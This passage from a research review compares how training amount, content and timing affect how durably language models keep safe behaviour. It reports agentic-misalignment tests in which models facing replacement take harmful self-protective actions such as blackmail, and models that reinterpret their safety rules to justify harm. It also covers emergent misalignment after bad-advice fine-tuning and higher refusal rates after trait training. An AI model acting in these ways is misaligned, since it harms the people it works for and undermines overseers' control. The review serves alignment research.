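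The first copy then preferred cheaper options in art, transportation and fashion, while the second took more pro-American positions on economic and cultural questions. Copies that received the documents and general instruction training, but no cheese conversations, showed these values less strongly. The pattern held on average over four training runs with different random seeds.

More cheese conversations might not have settled which value the model learned. Suppose that after midtraining, the odds are 9 to 1 that affordability, rather than American associations, explains the cheese preferences. Under Bayes' rule, each new example multiplies the odds by the ratio of its probabilities under the two explanations. If every preference is equally likely under both, the ratio is 1 and the odds remain 9 to 1 even after a million examples. If each example is just 1% more likely under American associations,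 500 examples shift the odds by a factor of about 145, to roughly 16 to 1 for American associations.

Language models don't apply Bayes' rule, but the calculation illustrates how the amount of training and its content interact. More training can't resolve an ambiguity that every example shares, but a slight change in content can make a large number of examples decisive. The honeypot results may have a similar explanation, since a response that merely avoids blackmail could come from a model that cares about ethics or from one that didn't notice the opportunity.

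Li and colleagues then tried the method on agentic misalignment, meaning harmful actions that a model takes to protect itself or its goals. The documents discussed a written specification of the model's intended values. It explained how fear of termination can distort judgment, and it drew on Buddhist ideas about impermanence. The fine-tuning examples were short conversations, while the tests put the model to work as a company's email agent that discovers it may be replaced:

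| Training | Qwen2.5-32B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 68% | 54% |
| Example conversations with written reasoning | 48% | 14% |
| Documents, then example conversations | 5% | 7% |

These are average rates of misaligned actions. Training on both the documents and the conversations gave much better results than training on either alone. One of the researchers explained in an online discussion of *Model Spec Midtraining* that these two models had already been trained as assistants, whereas the method normally starts from a base model. The method may therefore work better or worse on a base model than these results suggest.

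The combined method also used more training, since the documents added 41 million tokens. To test whether more fine-tuning could make up for leaving out the documents, Li and colleagues varied the number of example conversations from 1,250 to 80,000. Models trained on the documents did better at every number of examples. They matched the other models with about 40 times fewer examples for Qwen2.5, and 60 times fewer for Qwen3 when the examples contained no written reasoning.

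For Qwen3 with written reasoning, the documents reduced the number of examples needed by a factor of only about ten, and with enough examples both versions approached zero misaligned actions. So more training could substitute for the documents in at least one case, although the test had become too easy to show any remaining difference. These comparisons used one seed at each size.

The study's best-controlled comparison used the same number of tokens throughout. Li and colleagues wrote three specifications around the same five rules. The first stated only the rules, the second also explained the values behind them, and the third instead added detailed subrules to match the second's length. Both longer specifications led to fewer misaligned actions than the rules alone.

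The explanations had a clearer advantage on one failure, in which a model reinterprets its safety rules to justify a harmful action. In Qwen2.5, this happened 20% of the time with the bare rules, 12% with subrules and 2% with explanations. In Qwen3, the rates were 6%, 2% and 0%. Since the amount of training was equal, these differences must come from the content of the documents and conversations. But Li and colleagues measured them right after training and did not test which version would last longest.

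### Changing the reward or the algorithm

In *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) studied whether reinforcement learning could teach good behavior broadly. They created conversations about fifteen traits, including truthfulness, openness to correction and attention to risk, in twelve fields, such as health, law and engineering. Each conversation came with criteria for grading the model's response.

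One model was trained on a mix of 5% trait conversations and 95% ordinary reinforcement learning data. A comparison model was trained with the same amount of compute on ordinary data alone. The first model scored higher on 44 of 53 tests of alignment, safety, health and mental health, and its average score across all 53 was 9.1 percentage points higher. It was significantly better on 30 tests and significantly worse on 3. When the trait conversations were only about health, the model still improved on 17 of 19 tests unrelated to health.

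The trait model also refused more often, in 23.9% of responses on the alignment tests compared with 13.2% for the other model. Among prompts that neither model refused, the trait model still scored higher on 19 of 20 tests, so the extra refusals don't seem to explain the improvement.

Jagadeesh and colleagues tested whether the conversations or the reward produced the gains by training another model on the same conversations with a reward for general helpfulness and following instructions. That model did not improve significantly on any of ten representative tests, while the model trained with the trait reward improved significantly on seven. The amount of training, the prompts and the basic method were the same, so the gains came from the reward.

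This could count as evidence that the objective matters, since the reward is the objective in reinforcement learning. But it doesn't support the theory that safety training is shallow because its objective stops affecting later tokens. Both rewards applied to the model's whole response, but they differed in their standard for a good response. The rewritten answers in Anthropic's study made a similar change.

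Kutasov and colleagues made roughly the opposite change. They left the users' messages in their reinforcement learning data unchanged but added more varied background instructions and descriptions of tools, which were never useful for the task. Mixing in these modified examples made the model improve somewhat faster on the honeypot tests, which do involve tools. The context of training examples can therefore matter even when the requests stay the same.

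Google DeepMind tested the training algorithm more directly. Its researchers taught Gemini 3 Flash a set of positive traits by supervised fine-tuning, then tried a variant of DPO. For each prompt, the preferred response showed the trait and the rejected response came from a model that wasn't instructed to show it. The DPO variant only sometimes did slightly better than supervised fine-tuning on unfamiliar safety tests, and the researchers concluded that switching was not worthwhile.

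The comparison was informal, and the second method had extra information from the rejected responses. Even so, changing the algorithm had much less effect than changing the content did in the other studies. This suggests that the content of training matters more than the choice of standard loss, at least for generalization. Unusual losses could still have large effects, such as the one that Qi and colleagues designed to protect the first tokens.

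### What survives later fine-tuning

The experiments that most closely matched the amount of training did not include later fine-tuning meant to remove the behavior. A few others included further fine-tuning, but they controlled the amount of training less closely and had mixed results.

de la Fuente and Conmy took two versions of Qwen3-32B that Li and colleagues had released. One had trained on example conversations alone, and the other had first trained on documents. They fine-tuned both on unrelated questions that Qwen had answered itself. At its worst point, the version without documents had lost 88% of its improvement over the original model on agentic misalignment, compared with 39% for the version with documents. If training had lowered misaligned actions from 50% to 10%, for example, those losses would bring the rate back to about 45% and 26%.

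The difference in retention was large, but it came from one run per version, and the version with documents had received an extra stage of training. Either the content of the documents or the extra amount of training could have made the behavior last.

Brazilek and Tidmarsh found that the advantage of training on documents could disappear after further fine-tuning. They trained two copies of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on about 2,500 examples each, one on documents and the other on questions and answers about animals. On their test of compassion toward animals, the copy trained on documents scored 76.8% and the other scored 40.4%. After fine-tuning on 2,500 unrelated instruction examples, the scores were 47.9% and 41.7%. After 5,000, they were 52.2% and 51.7%, and the difference was no longer significant.

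The copy trained on documents had about 5.12 million relevant training tokens, compared with 0.19 million for the copy trained on questions and answers. It still lost its lead, despite the different format and 27 times as many tokens. However, unrelated instruction training eventually raised the score of the question-and-answer copy, so the test doesn't measure only values. Other changes in how the models answered could have hidden a lasting difference in values.

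In a separate experiment, Brazilek and Tidmarsh found that ordinary supervised fine-tuning greatly reduced compassion scores while reinforcement learning did not. This is a reason for caution about Anthropic's results, because a behavior that persists through reinforcement learning may still be easy to lose in supervised fine-tuning.

OpenAI first tested its trait model by adding instructions that pushed it and a comparison model toward bad medical advice. On five health and mental-health tests, the comparison model's average score fell from 0.395 to 0.144, while the trait model's fell from 0.455 to about 0.336. The two models used equal compute, so the amount of training can't explain why the trait model's score fell less. However, this test measures how well the models resist prompts, not how long the training lasts.

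The second test did update the weights. Jagadeesh and colleagues fine-tuned the trait model to give inaccurate or unsafe medical advice and did the same to a model that had not yet gone through reinforcement learning. Their scores fell by these amounts:

| Test | Without reinforcement learning | After trait training |
|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | 0.35 | 0.31 |
| HealthBench Professional | 0.30 | 0.21 |
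| General misalignment | 0.36 | 0.08 |
| Alignment questions | 0.46 | 0.07 |
| Following OpenAI's behavior rules | 0.27 | 0.16 |

The trait model lost nearly as much as the other model on HealthBench, which tests the kind of behavior the fine-tuning targeted. The trait model's main advantage was that the bad behavior spread less to other subjects. The trait training may therefore have done more to limit emergent misalignment than to protect good medical advice from direct retraining.

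The amount of training differed here, because the comparison model had received no reinforcement learning. Jagadeesh and colleagues acknowledge that a large amount of reinforcement learning might entrench aligned behavior even without the trait conversations. That would support the view that the amount of training determines how deeply behavior is embedded, though not for every kind of training. When Tice and colleagues pretrained models on 5.5 billion tokens about well-behaved AIs, the models still became broadly misaligned after fine-tuning on bad medical advice.

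## Does timing matter more than amount?

Several studies from 2026 suggest that how well a behavior lasts can depend on when a model learns it and what other data it sees at the time, even when the examples, their amount and the loss are the same. In the elasticity theory, the order of the data makes no difference, because the theory pools all of a model's training data into one average. Order also plays little part in the objective and requirements views.

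### Early exposure with extra training

Feng, Ghosal and colleagues (2026), in *Early Data Exposure Improves Robustness to Subsequent Fine-Tuning*, pretrained a model with 135 million parameters on about 10 billion tokens of general web text, post-trained it on a smaller target dataset, and then fine-tuned it on 200 million tokens of different data. In their controlled experiments, the target dataset was text about music and the fine-tuning data was text about chemistry. To test retention, they measured the loss on held-out music text before and after the chemistry training.

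The first experiment varied the share of the music data also used in pretraining, from 0% to 100% in steps of 25%. The music datasets had 30, 150 or 300 million tokens. In post-training, every model trained on its full music dataset, repeating it until the held-out loss stopped improving.

Early exposure made almost no difference to the music loss after post-training, but after the chemistry training, the models with more early exposure had lower music loss at all three dataset sizes. A developer who tested the models only at the end of post-training would have missed this difference.

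On the volume view, extra training could explain this result, because the early-exposed models were trained for up to one more pass over the music data. The increase could be small. If post-training took five passes, for example, one early pass would raise the total by 20%.

### The same data in a different place

In the second experiment, each model saw the music data exactly once, so none received extra training. Feng and colleagues varied only how much of the data came in pretraining and how much in post-training. Moving more of it into pretraining made the music loss worse right after post-training but better after the chemistry training.

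Recency can't explain this, since it would favor the models that had trained on music just before chemistry. The objective can't easily explain it either, because both stages trained the model to predict music text.

The best split is less clear. Feng and colleagues write that retention improved consistently as the early share rose, which would make it best to put all the music in pretraining. They also write that the optimum lies between the two extremes. Both statements can be true if the optimum is a compromise between learning the music well at first and retaining it later. *Resistance to Forgetting*, Feng's earlier report on the project, supports this reading. It used general web text in the last stage, and the model that saw all the music in pretraining resisted forgetting strongly but had learned the music less well. An even split typically gave the best performance right after post-training,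 whereas in the later paper performance at that point was best with no music in pretraining.

The experiment equalized tokens but not gradient steps. Spread over pretraining, 300 million music tokens make up about 3% of each batch. At the same batch size, they contribute to roughly 30 times as many steps as they would in a separate stage, with about a thirtieth of the weight in each. A defender of the volume view could measure volume in steps instead of tokens, but the advantage would still come from spreading the same amount of music among other text.

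The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of timing. The music that the model saw early was also mixed with web text, so either the earlier exposure or the mixing could have caused the better retention.

### A theory of specialized features

Feng and colleagues explain the effect with the same kind of simplified two-layer network that Springer and colleagues used, which learns the strongest features of the data first. They divide these features into three kinds. Invariant features have the same value in every training stage. Inconsistent features matter in every stage, but their required values differ between stages. Specialized features matter only for the target data, here the music.

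Pretraining may end before the network learns the weakest features. Suppose a specialized feature has strength 20 in the music data. If music makes up 3% of pretraining, its effective strength is 0.6, which may be enough for the network to learn it. Without music, its effective strength is zero.

Post-training can't make up for a lack of early exposure, because in the simplified network a feature that starts at zero stays there. Let the feature's value be a × b, with one weight in each layer, and let the loss be ½(ab − 1)². The gradient is (ab − 1)b for a and (ab − 1)a for b. If both weights are zero, both gradients are zero too, and the weights don't change however long training lasts. If early exposure has raised both weights to 0.1, both gradients are −0.099, so the feature can grow.

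A model without the specialized features can improve on music only by changing the inconsistent ones, which chemistry training then changes back. A model with specialized features can store part of what it learns about music in them. Chemistry text doesn't activate these features, so it produces no gradient on them. In the local forgetting formula, the update δ would then have no component in the directions that affect this part of the music loss.

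The idea is plausible, but the published proof has a problem. It requires the specialized features to be stronger than the inconsistent ones in the pretraining mix:

αβ > (1 − α)σ_pre + ασ_post

Here α is the share of target data in the mix, β is the strength of a specialized feature, and σ_pre and σ_post are the strengths of an inconsistent feature in pretraining and post-training. The proof also assumes that β is less than half the difference between σ_post and σ_pre. This makes σ_post more than 2β, so the right-hand side is more than 2αβ and the inequality can't hold.

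Dropping the second assumption removes the contradiction, and the conclusion about forgetting still follows if post-training gets close enough to its target. But the early-exposed network in the proof avoids forgetting partly because it never learned the inconsistent features, so it could not learn the parts of the chemistry task that depend on them. The real early-exposed models, however, generally learned the new task at least as well as the others.

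*Learning to Remember* (Feng, 2026), a thesis on the same experiments, describes the theory as an illustration of a possible mechanism rather than a proof about modern language models. Real networks also rarely have features at exactly zero, so post-training may be able to build new ones.

### Other tasks, replay and dropout

A model can forget less because it has learned less of the new task. To account for this, Feng and colleagues trained many versions with different settings and compared the best combinations of loss on the first task and loss on the new one. They tested four sequences: music then chemistry, music then instructions, instructions then chemistry, and instructions then music. In the 135-million-parameter model, early exposure gave better combinations in all four. It also helped the models retain more of their general language ability.

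The results were less uniform in a 1-billion-parameter model pretrained on about 20 billion tokens. Early exposure again helped with music. Early exposure to FLAN, an instruction dataset, helped preserve general ability but did not noticeably improve the tradeoff between retaining FLAN and learning the new task. Early exposure did improve retention of Tulu 3, a newer instruction dataset. Tulu 3 includes some safety examples, but the researchers measured loss over the whole dataset, which also contains chat, math, code and other material.

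Developers who can't change pretraining may be able to get some of the benefit during post-training. Feng and colleagues tested replay, making general web text 1% of the post-training data. They also tested dropout, which switches off a small random fraction of the network's internal values at each step so that the model can't rely too heavily on any one of them. Both improved retention in the smaller model, with or without early exposure, and they worked best when combined with early exposure.

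In the larger model, replay alone made little difference to retention of the target data, even at 10%. Dropout still helped, although it often worsened performance on general text. Combining early exposure, dropout and replay gave the best retention for a given level of performance on the new task.

These effects are hard to attribute to the amount of training, because dropout adds no data and replay adds text unrelated to the behavior the developer wants to preserve.

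### Familiar examples in a larger model

Feng and colleagues also looked for signs of the effect in the public model OLMo-2-7B. They fine-tuned its instruction-tuned version on 52 million tokens of chemistry text, then measured how much the loss had risen on 50,000 examples from its instruction training.

The model forgot less of the examples that were already familiar to the base model, meaning those on which the base model had a low loss. This was also true among examples on which the instruction-tuned model had done equally well, where loss rose about a quarter as much on familiar examples as on unfamiliar ones.

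This is weaker evidence than the controlled experiments, because an example can be familiar without having appeared in pretraining if its text is easy to predict. The matched comparison also has a simpler explanation, which is that instruction tuning had improved the familiar examples less, leaving less for the chemistry training to undo. Suppose instruction tuning lowered the loss on a familiar example from 1.2 to 1.0, and on a less familiar one from 1.8 to 1.0. If the chemistry training then undid a quarter of each improvement, the losses would rise by 0.05 and 0.20.

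The same explanation may apply to the first music experiment. If a model learned some of the music in pretraining, it needs a smaller change in post-training and loses less if later training reverses that change. A small post-training change can then go with good retention.

### When to start safety training

Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, varied when they added safety data. They pretrained four models, each with 1.7 billion parameters, on 600 billion tokens. All four trained on text that a filter had judged safe. For three of them, the researchers added example refusals and harmful web text rewritten to explain the danger, either from the start or after 20% or 60% of pretraining. The fourth trained only on the safe text.

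Some versions also inserted a special tag into harmful text. This makes it possible to use a decoding method called SafeBeam, which writes several candidate responses at once and discards those that the model considers most likely to lead to the tag. The best time to start depended on the test and on how the model generated its responses:

| Test | Best start with ordinary sampling | Best start with SafeBeam |
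|---|---|---|
| Harmful prompts, base model | 20–60% | 0% |
| Harmful requests after instruction tuning | 20–60% | 0% |
| Harmful requests after fine-tuning on math | About 20% | 0% |
| Requests with optimized jailbreak text | No clear difference | 20–60% |

The third row, which is the closest to a test of retention, suggests that adding safety data fairly early can help refusals survive harmless fine-tuning, but that the very start isn't always best. Feng and colleagues cite this paper as showing that safety interventions work better the earlier they begin, but its second version, from February 2026, doesn't support such a general claim.

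Sam and colleagues suggest that a model may need some general knowledge before it can learn more than shallow rules about safety. SafeBeam may benefit from an earlier start because it relies on a strong association between harmful text and the tag. This fits the finding that a simple classifier could separate safe from harmful text more easily using the internal states of models that had started earlier, especially with the tag.

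A later start also meant less safety data. If the share of safety data was constant once it began, the model that started at 0% received two and a half times as much as the one that started at 60%. Sam and colleagues acknowledge this but point out that more safety data did not consistently make the models safer. That is evidence against more always being better, but it doesn't show that timing was responsible, since safety could also peak at some intermediate amount of data. The reported variation for ordinary sampling comes from generating responses repeatedly, so it doesn't measure how much the results would change if the researchers repeated the pretraining.

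### When later exposure works better

Baek, Monti and colleagues (2026) found in *The Finetuner's Fallacy* that early exposure also helps models learn a specialized subject. They pretrained 1-billion-parameter models on 200 billion tokens, mixing in music, chemistry or mathematical-proof data, and then fine-tuned the models on the same subject. Early exposure lowered the final loss on the subject by 0.8% to 2.0%. Replaying general text during fine-tuning helped models that lacked early exposure, but they still did worse than early-exposed models without replay.

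Most of these comparisons did not equalize exposure. At a share of 5%, the early-exposed model had seen each music example about 33 times before fine-tuning began. *Front-Loading Reasoning* (Akter, Prabhumoye and colleagues, 2025) found that doubling the fine-tuning data did not let a model without reasoning data in pretraining catch up with models that had it. Both studies measured performance on the target subject, but not how well that performance survived later training on something else.

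One comparison by Baek and colleagues holds the amount of music data in pretraining fixed, and it favors a later start. Making music 1% of the last 20 billion tokens of pretraining gave better results than mixing it in from the beginning at any share they tried, including 0.1% of all 200 billion tokens. The 1% and 0.1% schedules both use 200 million music tokens, or nearly seven passes over a dataset of only 30 million. Tice and colleagues also found that the same amount of documents about aligned AIs worked better when added later, though each result came from a single run.

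### Rules first, exceptions later

In *Pretraining Curricula Enable Selective Fine-tuning*, Bruijns, Rubruck and colleagues (2026) changed the order of the training data while keeping the amount of each kind the same. They trained small transformers on invented descriptions of people. Some descriptions followed rules such as "anyone named Bob is a builder", and others broke them. The share of examples that broke the rules stayed at 40% throughout pretraining for one group of models and rose from 5% to 80% for the other. The researchers then trained both groups only on sentences that followed the rules.

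Afterward, both groups almost never broke the rules when they wrote freely. But when a prompt directly called for a rule, the models trained first on mostly rule-following examples gave less probability to answers that broke it. They also relied more on the first layer of the network to detect the word that triggered the rule. Their advantage can't come from training on more rule-following examples, or from training on them more recently, because their pretraining ended with mostly rule-breaking ones.

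In a second experiment, the models learned to copy either the first or the last symbol of a string, depending on the examples in the prompt. The researchers then trained them to refuse one of these two tasks. The refusals spread to the other task much more in models that had learned both tasks at once than in models where one task had dominated early training. Disabling the attention part of the second layer showed why. In models that had learned the tasks at different times, accuracy fell to about 2% on one task but stayed at 99% on the other. In models that had learned them together, it fell to about 52% and 43%. Of the 100 models trained on both tasks equally, the comparison included only the 22 that had learned to do both well.

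These experiments suggest that training order can determine whether two behaviors share the same parts of a network. Bruijns and colleagues did not train the models on anything else afterward, so the experiments don't measure retention. The results also complicate the case for mixing, because mixing the two copying tasks equally from the start led them to share parts of the network, while in the music experiments, spreading the target data through pretraining seemed to protect what the model learned from it. This may be because the copying tasks required conflicting answers to the same string, whereas music and web text are usually easy to tell apart.

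### From music to refusals

The second music experiment is the clearest evidence that the number of tokens alone does not determine retention. It is much weaker evidence about how to make refusals last, because the models were small and the researchers measured loss on text rather than the models' behavior. A lower average loss on refusals could mean only that a model has retained their wording, while whether it refuses depends mostly on the first few tokens of its response.

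Feng and colleagues also limited early exposure to one pass over the target data and did not test later preference training or reinforcement learning. Their pretraining runs were short by current standards. Longer pretraining can make models more sensitive to later changes, so the benefit of early exposure might be larger or smaller in a model trained on trillions of tokens.

Early exposure might protect refusals from fine-tuning on math but not from fine-tuning meant to remove them. Music and chemistry have little to do with each other, but harmful answers to harmful requests conflict with refusals, and Feng notes that it is unclear whether early exposure helps when later data conflicts with earlier data. If the theory of specialized features is right, a feature is safe only while later training leaves it inactive, and a harmful request would presumably activate the features that produce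 a refusal. The models that Tice and colleagues pretrained on documents about aligned AIs had no clear protection against fine-tuning on bad advice, which fits this prediction.
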